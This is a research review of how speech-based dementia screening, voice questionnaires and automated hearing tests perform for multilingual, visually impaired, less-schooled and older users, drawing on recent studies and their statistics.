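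All the multilingual participants were healthy, because the multilingual people with cognitive impairment whom Pahar and colleagues encountered did not have enough English to complete the assessment. The study therefore could not measure sensitivity for multilingual speakers. Most of the multilingual participants were also middle-aged, since few older people at the centres spoke enough English, so the study included few of the people most likely to need a dementia assessment.

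The false positive rates could be higher in practice. To test the Somali group, for example, the researchers added four fifths of its members to the training data, labelled as healthy, and tested the classifier on the rest. They repeated this until they had tested everyone. A service working with a new community would have no examples from that community to train on.

Every Somali speaker in the training data was healthy, so a classifier could learn to treat signs of a Somali background as evidence of good cognition. This would reduce false alarms but make the classifier more likely to miss dementia in Somali speakers.

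Recording conditions may also explain part of the gap. Many multilingual participants took the assessment in a community centre with a helper, and some recordings picked up other people's speech. Measured noise levels were similar across the groups, but a helper's words could still appear in the transcript.

### Does a South Yorkshire accent make dementia more likely to be diagnosed?

The first version of the paper highlighted that classifiers were more likely to label people with a South Yorkshire accent as having severe decline. The current version omits this from its abstract but keeps it in the results and conclusion. The finding refers to the South Asian group from Sheffield. The classifiers labelled 25% of this group (about 12 people) as having dementia, compared with 7% (about 4 people) of the group from Bradford in West Yorkshire.

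The evidence that accent caused this difference is weak. The labels came from language models that received only transcripts, so accent could affect the labels only through transcription errors. The groups also came from different community centres and may have differed in education or in what they talked about. The overall false positive rates were similar, at 35% in Sheffield and 31% in Bradford.

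### How the same communities did on paper tests

In a companion study, *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools*, Illingworth, Pahar and colleagues (2026) gave three paper tests, in English, to 200 healthy people from the same four community centres. The MoCA, an established test, wrongly classed 47.5% of them as impaired. It did worse than the classifiers in the first study, which suggests that at least part of the problem is not specific to AI.

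Two tests designed for people from many cultures did far better. The Rowland Universal Dementia Assessment Scale (RUDAS) misclassified 3.4%, and the Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE), which includes the RUDAS, misclassified 2%. Unlike the MoCA, neither test includes sentence repetition or serial subtraction. People with better English scored significantly higher on the MoCA, but not on the other two tests.

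A low false positive rate alone does not show that a test works, because a test that cleared everybody would have no false positives. There is some evidence that the RUDAS also detects dementia. eCALD's *Culturally appropriate cognitive screening tools* cites a 2009 comparison of 151 older people in which the RUDAS and the MMSE predicted dementia equally well, but cultural and language background affected only the MMSE.

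Neither the Multicultural Cognitive Examination (MCE) nor the RUDAS, which is part of it, can be given by phone without changes. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Swedish Version of the Multicultural Cognitive Examination*, 42 of the MCE's 100 points come from remembering pictures and reading clock faces. Another 30 come from the RUDAS, which includes drawing. The remaining 28 come from naming as many supermarket items as possible in a minute, which would work well by voice.

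The supermarket task may also be fairer than the usual fluency tasks. Illingworth and colleagues found that English proficiency correlated moderately with the number of animals people named (0.45), but only weakly and non-significantly with the number of supermarket items (0.14). People who shop in English need words for groceries but may rarely talk about animals.

Letter-based tasks can be harder still. Somali has no "p" sound, and when asked for words beginning with P, some Somali speakers gave words beginning with B. One person answered "book, bravo, bank, bye, balloon, pants". Only "pants" follows the rule, although the person had no trouble producing words.

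### How the two Sheffield studies fit together

Illingworth and colleagues also tested classifiers on answers to the CognoSpeak questions. The table shows the percentage of healthy people each type correctly cleared.

| Healthy group | Sound of the voice | Language features | Language model reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 86% | 86% | 88% |
| Somali | 84% | 45% | 51% |
| Chinese | 90% | 58% | 56% |
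| South Asian, West Yorkshire | 64% | 56% | 51% |
| South Asian, South Yorkshire | 95% | 51% | 50% |

The sound-based classifier classified 83% of the multilingual participants as unimpaired, close to the 86% for English-only speakers. The two text-based classifiers did so for only about 52% of the multilingual participants, so their false positive rate was almost the same as the MoCA's.

Both studies found that classifiers based on the words people use are biased against multilingual speakers. The bias was larger in the companion study by Illingworth and colleagues, possibly because its classifiers had no multilingual speakers in their training data. Pahar and colleagues added some to theirs, but Illingworth and colleagues do not describe doing so. The companion study also used Whisper's transcripts instead of NeMo's, and two labels (healthy or impaired) instead of three.

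The results for sound-based classifiers are less consistent. The companion study's average was good, but its false positive rate was 36% in the West Yorkshire group and 5% in the South Yorkshire group. This is the opposite of the accent pattern in the first study, and another reason to doubt that a South Yorkshire accent is the problem.

The two studies involve overlapping research teams and the same communities, so they do not independently confirm each other. Neither tested multilingual people with cognitive impairment, which is the main gap in the evidence. A sound-based classifier may look fair because it ignores vocabulary, but it could also miss early signs of dementia.

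### Could a classifier use markers that work in every language?

One proposed solution is to use speech features that change with dementia in all languages. *Cross-Linguistic Acoustic Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment Across Interactive and Single-Speaker Speech Tasks* (Ikeuchi, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2026) looked for such features in five sets of recordings in English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese. Timing features, mainly pauses, were useful in all five. Speech rate was less useful when people talked freely about their own lives, and the most useful pitch features differed between languages.

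The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen impaired person a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unimpaired one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With the smallest sets of features, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.79.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, checked whether 70 features differed in the same direction between impaired and healthy people in four collections of English and Mandarin speech. The direction was inconsistent for 59 of them, including silence, which took up a larger share of impaired people's recordings in three collections but a smaller share in the fourth. Pronouns and function words, such as "the" and "of", were more common in impaired speech in all four.

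The figure of 59 inconsistent features out of 70 is close to what chance alone would produce. A feature with no connection to dementia would point in a random direction in each of the four collections, so the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 87.5%. If all 70 features were like this, about 61 would be inconsistent. The result is therefore better evidence that most of these features are weak than that they truly reverse from one language to another.

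The two studies are compatible. Ikeuchi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each collection, so a feature could be useful in all of them even if its direction or best cut-off differed. Lu and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on three collections worked on the fourth, which is closer to what a new service needs. Their text-based model had an average AUC of 0.77, but only 0.52 on the hardest collection. Adding a few selected features raised the lowest AUC to 0.62, although the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero.

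Neither study analyzed people speaking a second language separately. Pauses could reliably indicate cognitive impairment among native speakers of English, Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese, and still be misleading for a Japanese speaker answering in English.

Another approach is to remove information about language from the data before classifying it. *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Detection* (2026) reports that, with this method, a cut-off chosen in some languages came close to its intended sensitivity in a new one. Parkinson's disease affects the control of speech movements, which may be fairly easy to separate from language. Dementia affects language itself, so the same method could remove some of the evidence needed to detect it.

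### Scoring the answers instead of the speaking style

A system could avoid judging speaking style by giving a standard test and marking the answers. *Agentic Cognitive Profiling* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried this with eight spoken tasks, including repeating digits, naming animals and recalling a word list. A language model interprets each answer, and ordinary code counts the points. After a second check for mistakes, the system compares the scores with those of people of similar age and education.

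The researchers had transcripts from 402 older Cantonese speakers and kept 68 people for testing. The system's marks matched the human marks exactly about 90% of the time. When the language model did the counting itself, exact agreement on one word-recall task fell from 94% to 28%. The best version classified 85% of people correctly, compared with 79% for the best conventional text classifier, but it identified only 72% of those at risk of Alzheimer's disease.

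This method has an advantage for people with an accent. If a woman recalls "velvet" after a long pause, she gets the point, and a clinician can check the transcript. A pause would matter only if it led the system to cut her off or used up the time in a timed task. However, all the participants were proficient in Cantonese, and people transcribed the recordings by hand. Kang and colleagues did not test second-language speakers or the effect of speech recognition errors.

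A test scored on people's answers can still have unfair questions. The MoCA is scored this way, and it misclassified nearly half of the healthy participants in Yorkshire. An automated version would probably repeat those errors unless designers replaced the tasks that depend most on language, for example by using supermarket items instead of animals.

### Separate norms and personal baselines

Norms are the scores of healthy people with similar characteristics, such as age and education, and could also account for language. The simplest adjustment is a lower cut-off. When Illingworth and colleagues lowered the MoCA's cut-off from 26 to 23, the false positive rate fell from 47.5% to 19.5%, and English proficiency no longer significantly affected who passed. They had not tested anyone with cognitive impairment, so they could not measure how many impaired people the lower cut-off would miss.

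A single cut-off for an ethnic group would be crude. In the same study, MoCA scores rose by about 0.7 points with each of the four steps from basic English to first-language English, and by about 0.2 points with each year of education. Two people in the same group could therefore differ by several points if one is a fluent graduate and the other has basic English and little schooling. Norms based on proficiency and education would fit individuals better, but would require test results from many more people, including some with diagnosed impairment.

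Schmück proposes comparing each speaker with their own earlier recordings, so that a person who has always spoken English slowly would not look impaired because of it. This could suit a service that calls people regularly, but it cannot help at a first assessment. Any decline that began before the first recording would also look normal.

### Testing people in their first language

Testing people in their first language would remove the need to perform in English and could include people missing from the Sheffield studies. A multilingual voice system might also avoid some problems with interpreters, who can unintentionally change instructions or answers.

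Translating a cognitive test is not enough to adapt it to another language. Illingworth and colleagues mention an Egyptian Arabic version of another cognitive test, whose developers had to replace words beginning with "P" with words beginning with "Sh". In *A National Memory Clinic Survey to Assess Provision*, 70% of the responding services in England and Wales used alternative tests for minority groups. One service said that results were difficult to interpret for staff who did not speak the language.

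Classifiers can perform worse in languages with less training data. Haghbin and colleagues tested two classifiers that labelled people as healthy, having MCI or having Alzheimer's disease. The rate of correct identification, averaged across the three categories, was 57% to 62% for English speakers but only 44% to 48% for Spanish speakers, who made up about a sixth of the collection. Whisper's transcripts were also less accurate in Spanish. Assessing people in their first language could therefore replace a bias against second-language speech with a bias against that first language.

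For now, the evidence is stronger for a human examiner using the RUDAS or a properly adapted test in the person's first language than for a speech classifier. If a service uses software, scoring the person's answers to carefully chosen tasks is easier to justify than scoring how they speak.

### What about regional dialects?

The Sheffield findings do not show that native speakers of regional dialects get more false positives. Pahar and colleagues recruited English-only speakers from across the UK but did not report results by accent. Other checks for bias have similar gaps. In *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection*, Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues (2026) examined bias by gender, age and depression in classifiers trained on part of DementiaBank.

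*Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review, cites research showing that software can treat minority dialects unfairly when classifying language as well as when transcribing speech. A dementia classifier could mistake a dialect's grammar for simplified grammar. Long pauses should be less of a problem, because native dialect speakers are not searching for words in a second language.

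The West Yorkshire result is the closest the Sheffield studies come to testing accent separately from proficiency. More than half of that group had a first-language English rating, yet the sound-based classifier in the companion study wrongly flagged 36% of the group. Limited English therefore probably doesn't fully explain the errors. Accent may have contributed, but everyone in the group came through the same community centre, so the room or the equipment could also have affected the recordings.

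## Does speech remove the barriers of poor sight, low literacy and unfamiliar devices?

Speech lets people answer a health questionnaire that they cannot see or read, and small trials suggest that many older people can complete one this way. Speech helps much less with cognitive tests, many of which use pictures or skills learned at school. It doesn't make an unfamiliar device easy to use, because people still have to know when to talk and what kind of answer the software can process.

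### Answering a form without seeing it

Cuadra, Breuch and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Forms for All*, tested a tablet app that reads a geriatric assessment aloud. Its 47 questions cover daily activities, health and social support, and the answers help doctors decide, for example, whether a patient can tolerate surgery. People can answer by talking or tapping a button. Ten people with an average age of 80 tried the app, and all finished, taking about 16 minutes on average.

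One participant was a blind man of 56 who normally needed help with every digital form. He called the app "a prayer answered". In his first session, though, the app showed "one moment please" on the screen while it processed an answer but made no sound, so he thought it had missed his reply and repeated himself. The researchers stopped the session, partly because the tablet was faulty, and added a typing sound that played during the wait. He completed the questionnaire the next day.

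The app also needed a tap to turn on the microphone because of a restriction in the tablet's web browser, so a blind person at home might need someone else to start the assessment. Smart speakers respond to a spoken wake word, but someone usually has to set them up with a phone app first. An ordinary phone call avoids both problems, although people still have to read if the service posts an invitation letter or asks for a signed consent form.

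To check the app's accuracy, a nurse practitioner watched the recordings and noted the answers she would have entered. The app's record matched hers 92.8% of the time, counting correctly skipped questions as matches. The 42 mismatches included 12 each of wrongly skipped questions, blank answers and answers the app classified differently. In the other 6, the screen showed a different question from the one the app had asked aloud, which a blind person could not have noticed. Participants were free to invent their answers, so the study measured how well the app recorded what they said, not whether it gave a true picture of their health.

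Some systems add an animated face, which might help people with hearing loss if its lip movements closely match the words. A person with poor sight may not be able to read the lips and will also miss any instruction that appears only on the screen.

### Cognitive tests without pictures

Many cognitive tests ask people to name an animal in a drawing, describe a scene or copy a cube. Reading the instructions aloud doesn't help someone who can't see the picture. The problem also affects speech classifiers, because the DementiaBank recordings and the online tool in the Sheffield research both include picture description. A person with poor sight may hesitate and leave out details because the picture looks blurred to them, and a classifier could mistake both for signs of dementia.

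The simplest way to assess people with poor sight is to leave out the visual tasks. The MoCA-Blind drops trail-making (joining numbers and letters in order), cube copying, clock drawing and picture naming, which are worth 8 of the MoCA's 30 points. The remaining tasks don't require sight, so in principle a person could do them by phone.

The shorter MoCA-Blind misses many people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI). Yee, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Acceptability and Pilot Diagnostic Accuracy of a Visually Independent Test*, cite a sensitivity of only 44%. One likely reason is that the deleted tasks test planning and visuospatial ability, so the test can overlook someone whose decline mainly affects these. However, the MoCA-Blind is better than the full test at correctly identifying people without impairment, according to *Detection of vision and /or hearing loss*.

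Because the non-visual score is less sensitive, *The Relationship Between Cognitive Status and Known Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* cites advice to give the full MoCA where possible and to interpret the total and non-visual scores separately. A phone service cannot give the full test. Where both versions are available, someone has to decide who takes which. In *Optimizing Evaluation of Older Adults With Vision and/or Hearing Loss*, that decision depended on participants' own reports of their sight or on the assessor's opinion, so two people with the same eyesight could have taken different tests.

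Deleting tasks also changes the score that should count as a fail. Yip, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *The Hong Kong version of Montreal Cognitive Assessment for the Visually Impaired*, compare their own cut-off with those from earlier studies:

| Version of the MoCA-Blind | Cut-off (out of 22) | People whose scores researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | Sighted people, with more than 10 years of schooling |
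| Malay | 9 | Older people with vision impairment, schooling not reported |
| Hong Kong, first study | 7 | 51 older people with vision impairment, 91% of them illiterate or with six years of schooling or less |
| Hong Kong, Yip and colleagues | 12 | 123 care-home residents with severe vision impairment, a quarter of them with no formal education |

Someone who scores 14 would fail the original version and pass the other three. Yip and colleagues suggest that schooling may explain the difference. The cut-offs also have different purposes. A cut-off of 18 is meant to detect MCI, whereas both Hong Kong studies looked for dementia, which lowers scores further.

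Yip and colleagues chose a cut-off of 12 because it agreed best with the residents' results on a Cantonese MMSE. This is a weak standard for people with severe vision loss, since the MMSE normally includes tasks that need sight. At that cut-off, the test flagged 30 of the 36 residents whom doctors had diagnosed with dementia (83%), but also 32 of the 87 without a diagnosis. Some of those 32 may have had unrecognised dementia, which the researchers describe as a problem in Hong Kong's care homes. The published table appears to swap sensitivity and specificity, because its "sensitivity" falls as the cut-off rises, although a higher cut-off can't flag fewer people.

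Another approach is to replace the visual tasks instead of deleting them. Yee and colleagues' test battery, VISION-Cog, has nine tests that use touch and hearing to assess memory, language, attention, executive function and perceptual-motor skills. In a pilot study in Singapore, 37 older people with poor near vision completed both VISION-Cog and the ordinary MoCA. Neurologists examined the 22 who had failed the MoCA and found that 13 (59%) had normal cognition. Poor sight may have caused many of these false alarms, though limited schooling could have contributed.

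VISION-Cog correctly classified all the impaired participants in the main analysis and 78% of the unimpaired ones, but the evidence is weak. Neurologists diagnosed MCI in 9 people, but the published percentages fit only 7 impaired people. A perfect result in 7 people is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 59%. The researchers also chose the cut-off that worked best for these participants. For people who had passed the MoCA, a neurologist reviewed their case histories but did not examine them.

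The battery takes about an hour, and its touch-based tasks need physical materials and an examiner in the room. A phone service could therefore use only part of it, and would have to test the accuracy of that part separately.

### When hearing is also poor

Designers usually offer speech to people who cannot see well and text to people who cannot hear well. Neither works reliably for people with both problems, and almost a quarter of Swiss nursing-home residents have both.

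Developers of adapted tests often leave out people with both poor sight and hearing loss. Yee and colleagues used a microphone to amplify the instructions for people with hearing loss, but excluded anyone with severe loss. *Adaptation and validation of the modified Egyptian Arabic version of Addenbrooke's Cognitive*, which adapts another cognitive test for people with poor sight, acknowledges that such tests are hard to make accessible to people who also have hearing loss. Neither study measured how many points a person loses when both sight and hearing are impaired.

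People with some remaining sight and hearing may do best with sound and text together. One woman in Cuadra and colleagues' study wore hearing aids for poor hearing and had only fair vision with glasses. She completed the questionnaire without difficulty by listening to each question while reading it, using the text to check what she had heard.

Omidi and colleagues describe similar differences among people who tested Lola, a tool for dementia caregivers. Those with low vision or little computer experience preferred voice, while those with hearing loss found audio-only output frustrating. A phone call provides only sound, so someone with both low vision and hearing loss has no text to check when they are unsure of a word.

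### What spoken questions still demand

Illiteracy and low health literacy are different problems. A person with low health literacy has trouble finding, understanding or using health information, but may still read a newspaper easily. Speech helps people who are illiterate by removing the need to read, but a person with low health literacy may still not know what "incontinence" means or whether a daily aspirin counts as a medicine.

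A difficult text is still difficult when software reads it aloud. Omidi and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT answered questions about dementia at a 12th-grade reading level, the last year of US high school. A voice system built on a similar model could speak to patients at the same level unless its designers limit its vocabulary and sentence length.

Long lists of options can be harder to follow when heard than when read. The Karnofsky Performance Scale, for example, rates how well a person functions in steps of ten percentage points, each with its own description. Listeners have to compare these descriptions from memory because they can't look back at them as readers can. Cuadra and colleagues could not find a manageable way to ask this question aloud, so they left it out. The wording was also a problem because it was written for clinicians.

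The researchers shortened other questions by splitting them. The app first asks whether the person has gained or lost weight, and asks how much only if the answer is yes. This replaces a spoken list of weight ranges, so everyone has less to remember, including people with early memory problems who read well.

A conversational system can also explain a word. In one of Cuadra and colleagues' examples, a person asks what "grooming" means, and the app mentions brushing teeth, shaving and personal hygiene. This helps only if the person realises they have not understood and feels able to ask. Someone who takes "grooming" to mean brushing a dog may answer "not limited".

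The right pace also varies from person to person. One participant, who mentioned dyslexia, wanted the voice slightly slower, while two others found the whole process irritatingly slow and said they would rather read and tap.

People with less schooling can struggle with a health questionnaire even in their own language. *Improving Care for Spanish-Speaking Older Adults with Breast Cancer* describes a trial of a Spanish geriatric assessment that 181 women completed on a tablet or paper. Women with less education were more likely to need help and took significantly longer. The trial did not include a spoken version, so it cannot show how much of the difficulty came from reading and how much from the questions themselves.

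### Why schooling changes cognitive scores

Several common test tasks use skills that people learn at school. To spell a word backwards, a person has to know how to spell it. Serial subtraction, usually counting down from 100 in sevens, is easier for someone who has practised mental arithmetic. In letter fluency tasks, people are asked for as many words as possible beginning with a particular letter, which is a strange request to someone who never learned to divide words into letters. All three tasks can be done by phone, so a test that requires no reading can still favour people who went to school.

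School also gives people practice at being tested. Pupils learn to memorise arbitrary lists, work within time limits and answer questions the teacher already knows the answers to. An older person who never attended school may have an excellent memory for family events or market prices but little experience of repeating five unrelated words.

Scores on the vision-free test in Hong Kong differed widely by education. In Yip and colleagues' study, the median score out of 22 was 9 for residents with no formal education, 10 for those with primary schooling, 14 for those who had reached the third year of secondary school, and 15 for those who had reached the fifth year or beyond. A cut-off of 12 would therefore flag more than half of the residents in each of the two least educated groups.

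Age probably explains much of this gap. After adjusting for age, Yip and colleagues found that each step up in schooling added about 0.65 points, which would amount to about 2 points between the lowest and highest groups. That can still decide whether someone near the cut-off passes. But people with less schooling have a higher risk of dementia, so a generous correction for schooling could hide real cases, as with hearing loss.

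The MoCA-Basic, a version of the MoCA for people with little or no schooling, replaces several tasks that depend on schooling. People name fruits instead of words beginning with a letter, and they work out ways to pay for an item instead of repeatedly subtracting 7. It also drops the cube and clock drawings. But people still have to name pictured animals and pick out objects in an overlapping drawing, so they need to be able to see. The MoCA-Blind doesn't require sight but keeps letter fluency and serial subtraction, so neither version suits someone who is blind and never went to school.

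### ASCAPE-HS: spoken questions, tapped answers

A tool can read its questions aloud without requiring a spoken answer. Hwang, Butler and colleagues (2026) designed ASCAPE-HS, a tablet tool for older people in Australian prisons, and describe it in *Equitable Digital Frailty Screening for Marginalized Older Adults Using Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview*. Fifty of its questions make up a Frailty Index, which counts how many health problems from a list a person has.

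The tool plays each question automatically through headphones, and the person can replay it as often as they like or skip it. Every answer has a simple picture beside it. Tapping an answer plays it aloud, so the person can hear it before pressing "Next" to confirm. A tutorial lets people practise first. Because people answer by tapping, the tool needs no speech recognition, and an accent or a long pause cannot cause an error.

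Twenty people aged 47 to 93 from the Sydney area tried the tool. Five had not finished high school, and nine scored in the impaired range on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA). All 20 completed the questionnaire in about 15 to 20 minutes, and the researchers noted no navigation errors or requests for help. The average usability score was 79 out of 100, a good score. Sixteen people preferred tapping and a simple screen, though a few asked for other options, such as spoken answers.

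Some missing answers had little to do with the format. Seven people did not give their height and four did not give their weight, perhaps because they did not know them. Several people also wanted an "unsure" option or a way to add an explanation for the health professional.

UNSW Sydney, the university that led the project, presents the tool as suitable for older adults with low literacy. The trial supports this only indirectly, because Hwang and colleagues recorded schooling but not reading ability. They also recruited partly through flyers and sent participants an information sheet and consent form, which could have discouraged people who cannot read. They excluded anyone with diagnosed dementia or too little English to use the tool alone.

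The trial measured usability and acceptability, not accuracy. A person can answer 50 questions easily and still misunderstand some of them. The researchers plan to compare the tool with traditional screening among older people who have been in contact with the justice system.

### Using a voice device for the first time

Talking to a device has rules that people must learn, even though almost everyone is used to talking. *Exploring How Older Adults Use a Smart Speaker–Based Voice Assistant* (Kim, 2021) describes 18 people aged 74 to 91 using an Amazon Echo for the first time. All of them regularly used a computer, but many still forgot to say the wake word "Alexa", and one man said "Alaska" instead.

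The older adults' requests were often long, and some contained a second question. The smart speaker sometimes stopped listening partway through, and the person, not realising it had stopped, waited for a reply. When one woman paused after asking about "the status of", Alexa gave her a definition of "status". Kim expects people to make fewer wake-word mistakes with practice, and considers composing a concise command the bigger problem.

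The software leads an assessment call, but people have to know when to answer. In Cuadra and colleagues' study, the app did not record answers that people gave while it was still reading the options. An 83-year-old web developer answered too early and waited 27 seconds before repeating himself. A 64-year-old woman kept answering early and took about 18 minutes, the second-longest time in the group. Both had described themselves as very confident with computers.

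People also give long answers to narrow questions. Cuadra and colleagues' app used GPT-4, a language model, to match each answer to one of the permitted options. When a 99-year-old participant answered a question about dressing by mentioning occasional trouble hooking a bra, the app correctly chose "limited a little". The model could also choose an option that the answer didn't clearly support. In an example from the design stage, the answer to a question about shopping was that a grandson sometimes comes along. The model recorded this as shopping "with some help", although the grandson might only come for company.

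An earlier version of the questionnaire, which ran on Alexa, appeared more accurate. Cuadra, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing the v-RFA, a voice assistant-based geriatric assessment*, report that it recorded 98.92% of answers correctly. But the ten testers were doctors and nurses pretending to be patients, so they probably gave tidier answers than real patients would. Even so, three of them wanted Alexa to speak more slowly, and one wanted to explain why a task was impossible without help.

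Buttons can help when speech recognition fails. In the tablet study, an 87-year-old woman who spoke English as a second language said that she was "widowed", but the recogniser wrote "video". The app asked again and made the same error. On the third attempt, after about 15 minutes of talking, she used the buttons for the first time. She later said that the question had been painful, so the repetition probably upset her as well as wasting time. Speech also helped when a tap failed, and a woman with arthritis switched to speaking when her fingers hurt. Eight of the ten participants used both methods.

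People with MCI may especially benefit from having more than one way to answer. Schmidt, Isbel and colleagues (2025) reviewed 83 studies in *Examining Technology Perspectives of Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment* and found a preference for combining speech, text or pictures, and touch. They explain that MCI can make it harder to remember commands and correct errors, and that frustration can increase the fear of making mistakes. An unfamiliar device may therefore be hardest to use for the people a cognitive screen is meant to find.

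Some people give up on a voice assistant before trying it. *A Question of Access* (Nallam et al., 2020) recruited 14 low-income older adults to try a prototype voice assistant for health information. Four left because they thought it might be hard to learn. The other ten saw benefits in such a device, but several worried about needing a constant internet connection. Some people went to restaurants with free Wi-Fi to save money.

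The research methods make it hard to judge how people with low literacy would cope. Nallam et al. gave participants a written script to read to the device, while a researcher controlled its replies. Kim's participants relied mostly on printed cards for their first few commands. Both methods helped people try a range of functions, but neither shows that someone who cannot read could learn to use the device.

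Worries about privacy can affect what people will say. Six of the ten studies that Klaassen and colleagues reviewed reported such concerns. Some of Kim's participants thought they would have to store their personal information in the speaker, and one asked whether another person could use the speaker to find out her bank balance. Someone with similar fears might complete a health assessment but leave out a fall, a drinking problem or a low mood.

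### When a helper takes part

Many older people need help with a digital assessment. Cuadra and colleagues built their voice app partly in response to a study of 3,456 cancer patients, in which only 58% completed a web-based geriatric assessment on their own. Another 30% had help, and someone else filled in the form for the remaining 12%. Frailer patients were more likely to need help, so a service that accepted only unaided answers would exclude many of the people who most need assessment.

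All ten participants completed the spoken version, but this does not show that speech would close this gap. They were volunteers, not patients about to have surgery, and three of them already filled in digital forms without help. Researchers were also in the room, where they interrupted two sessions to explain another way to answer and reminded a frustrated participant that she could tap. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar patients to the web or voice version and count how many finished without help.

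A helper can improve the answers to a questionnaire by reading out medicine labels or remembering the date of a fall, but can also answer for the person and be wrong. For example, a daughter may say that her father bathes alone because she doesn't know that he stopped bathing after a fall.

The Alexa version of the geriatric assessment included a question about whether the person had received help. If the answer is yes, a clinician knows to be careful, but can't tell which answers came from the patient and which from the helper.

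A helper's presence also makes spoken answers less private. A woman who depends on her son may not want to say in front of him that she is incontinent or feels unloved. With ASCAPE-HS, she could hear the question through headphones and tap her answer instead of saying it.

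## Can a system tell why a user is struggling?

A system can ask people whether they have trouble hearing, test their hearing, or infer a problem from the conversation. Asking takes seconds but misses many people with hearing loss. Automated hearing tests are more reliable, although researchers have tried the voice-operated ones mainly in laboratories. Inference is the weakest method on its own, because hearing loss, an unfamiliar dialect, confusion about the device and cognitive decline can all make a person ask the system to repeat itself.

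All three methods are forms of user-status detection, which means finding out whether a user can hear, see, read, understand and operate the system.

### Asking people about their hearing

Many people with hearing loss say they hear well. Tsimpida, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2020) analysed data on 9,666 people in the English Longitudinal Study of Ageing and found that self-reports were not sensitive enough to detect hearing loss (*Comparison of Self-reported Measures of Hearing With an Objective Audiometric Measure*). Self-reports missed almost a third of the people whose hearing loss showed up on a screening device, according to *Is Hearing Loss a Risk Factor for Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease?*, which uses the same survey.

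Patients at memory clinics underreport hearing loss. AMJ's *Hearing Loss in Mild Cognitive Impairment* describes a 2026 study by Hendel of 40 patients with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 60 older adults with normal cognition. Around a third of the patients with MCI reported no hearing problems although tests showed hearing loss. The proportion did not differ significantly among people with normal cognition, so MCI may not be the reason, but with groups this small the study could have missed a moderate difference.

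Published figures for how accurately a single question detects hearing loss vary widely. *Prevalence and risk factors of self-reported hearing loss, tinnitus, and dizziness* cites a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 74%. *Prevalence and risk factors of hearing loss in the Chinese population* cites a validation study in which one question identified every older person with moderate or worse loss and had a specificity of 84.5%.

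Results were much poorer at a US day clinic for older adults. Mamo, Krysko and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Detection of Untreated Hearing Loss in a Comprehensive Care Setting*, had medical assistants ask 49 people one question and then measured their hearing. The answers suggested hearing loss in 71% of the people who had it, but also in 8 of the 14 people with normal hearing (57%). A positive answer was therefore only 1.25 times as common among people with hearing loss as among people without it. Most of the people with hearing loss had mild loss, which is easier to overlook, and the sample was small.

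Cognitive impairment can also make people report more difficulty than a hearing test would predict. *Lack of Association between Audiogram and Hearing Disability Measures* mentions earlier research in which memory-clinic patients reported fewer problems than their caregivers did. But in its own sample of mainly hearing-aid users, people with dementia tended to report more difficulty than people with normal cognition and similar hearing. A person may say "I can't hear people properly" because they lose track of the conversation.

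### How a digits-in-noise test works

A digits-in-noise test finds the noise level at which a person can still repeat spoken digits. *Hearing loss and cognitive decline in the general population* describes a version that takes three minutes:

1. A recording plays three digits, such as "6-2-4", in background noise. At first the voice and the noise are equally strong, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels.
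2. The person repeats the digits.
3. After a correct answer, the program makes the next voice recording quieter. After a wrong answer, it makes the next one louder.
4. After 24 sets of digits, the program averages the signal-to-noise ratio over the last 20.

The test tends to get harder if a person gets more than half the sets right and easier if they get fewer than half right, so it settles near the level at which they get half right. This level is called the speech recognition threshold, and a lower threshold means better hearing. In an experiment with a Dutch test, people with normal hearing averaged −9.6 decibels, at which the noise has about nine times the power of the voice. People with hearing loss averaged −2.0.

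The test suits home use because the result depends mainly on the ratio of voice to noise, so a person can choose a comfortable volume and nobody has to calibrate the phone. Digits are among the first words people learn in a language, so the test requires little vocabulary. The World Health Organization uses the test in its hearWHO app.

Herrmann and Cui cite strong correlations, above 0.7, between digits-in-noise results and standard pure-tone hearing tests. But the tone test measures the quietest sounds a person can detect, while the digits test measures whether they can understand speech in noise, which matters more for a voice assessment.

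### Hearing tests that people take by talking

Entering digits on a telephone keypad avoids speech recognition errors but is awkward for callers with poor sight or stiff fingers. Spoken answers remove that problem. A scoping review, *Applications of automatic speech recognition and text-to-speech technologies for hearing assessment* (Fatehifar, Schlittenlacher and Almufarrij, 2025), found 28 studies of these technologies. In seven of them, automatic speech recognition captured spoken answers accurately enough to measure thresholds without a human supervisor.

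*Speech Audiometry at Home* (Ooster, Krueger and colleagues, 2020) describes a hearing test on an Amazon Echo smart speaker. It uses sentences instead of digits. The sentences, such as "Peter sees eighteen old rings", are built from a fixed set of 50 words. A synthetic voice plays 20 of them in noise, and the person repeats what they understood. The program counts the correct words and adjusts the difficulty of the next sentence. The 46 participants included 30 older listeners in three groups, with normal hearing, mild loss or moderate loss. The average age in each group was only 61 to 63.

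The smart speaker had an area under the curve (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.95 for detecting an abnormal result on a clinic's speech test and 0.85 for detecting hearing loss on a pure-tone test. At one cut-off, its sensitivity for pure-tone hearing loss was 75% and its specificity 73%, no better than the 80% and 74% cited for a single question. These figures come from different groups of people, so they don't show that a question works equally well. The AUC of 0.95 is more relevant to a service that has to detect whether a caller can follow speech.

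The Echo smart speaker also made some people's hearing look worse than it was. When a listener paused during an answer, the Echo sometimes stopped listening before the answer was finished, so the program could mark words as missed even though the person had understood them. The speech recogniser missed 6.7% of the words that older listeners repeated correctly, compared with 4.2% for young adults. In about nine of the 424 runs, all by older listeners, it recognised none of the test words in an answer and the person had to start again.

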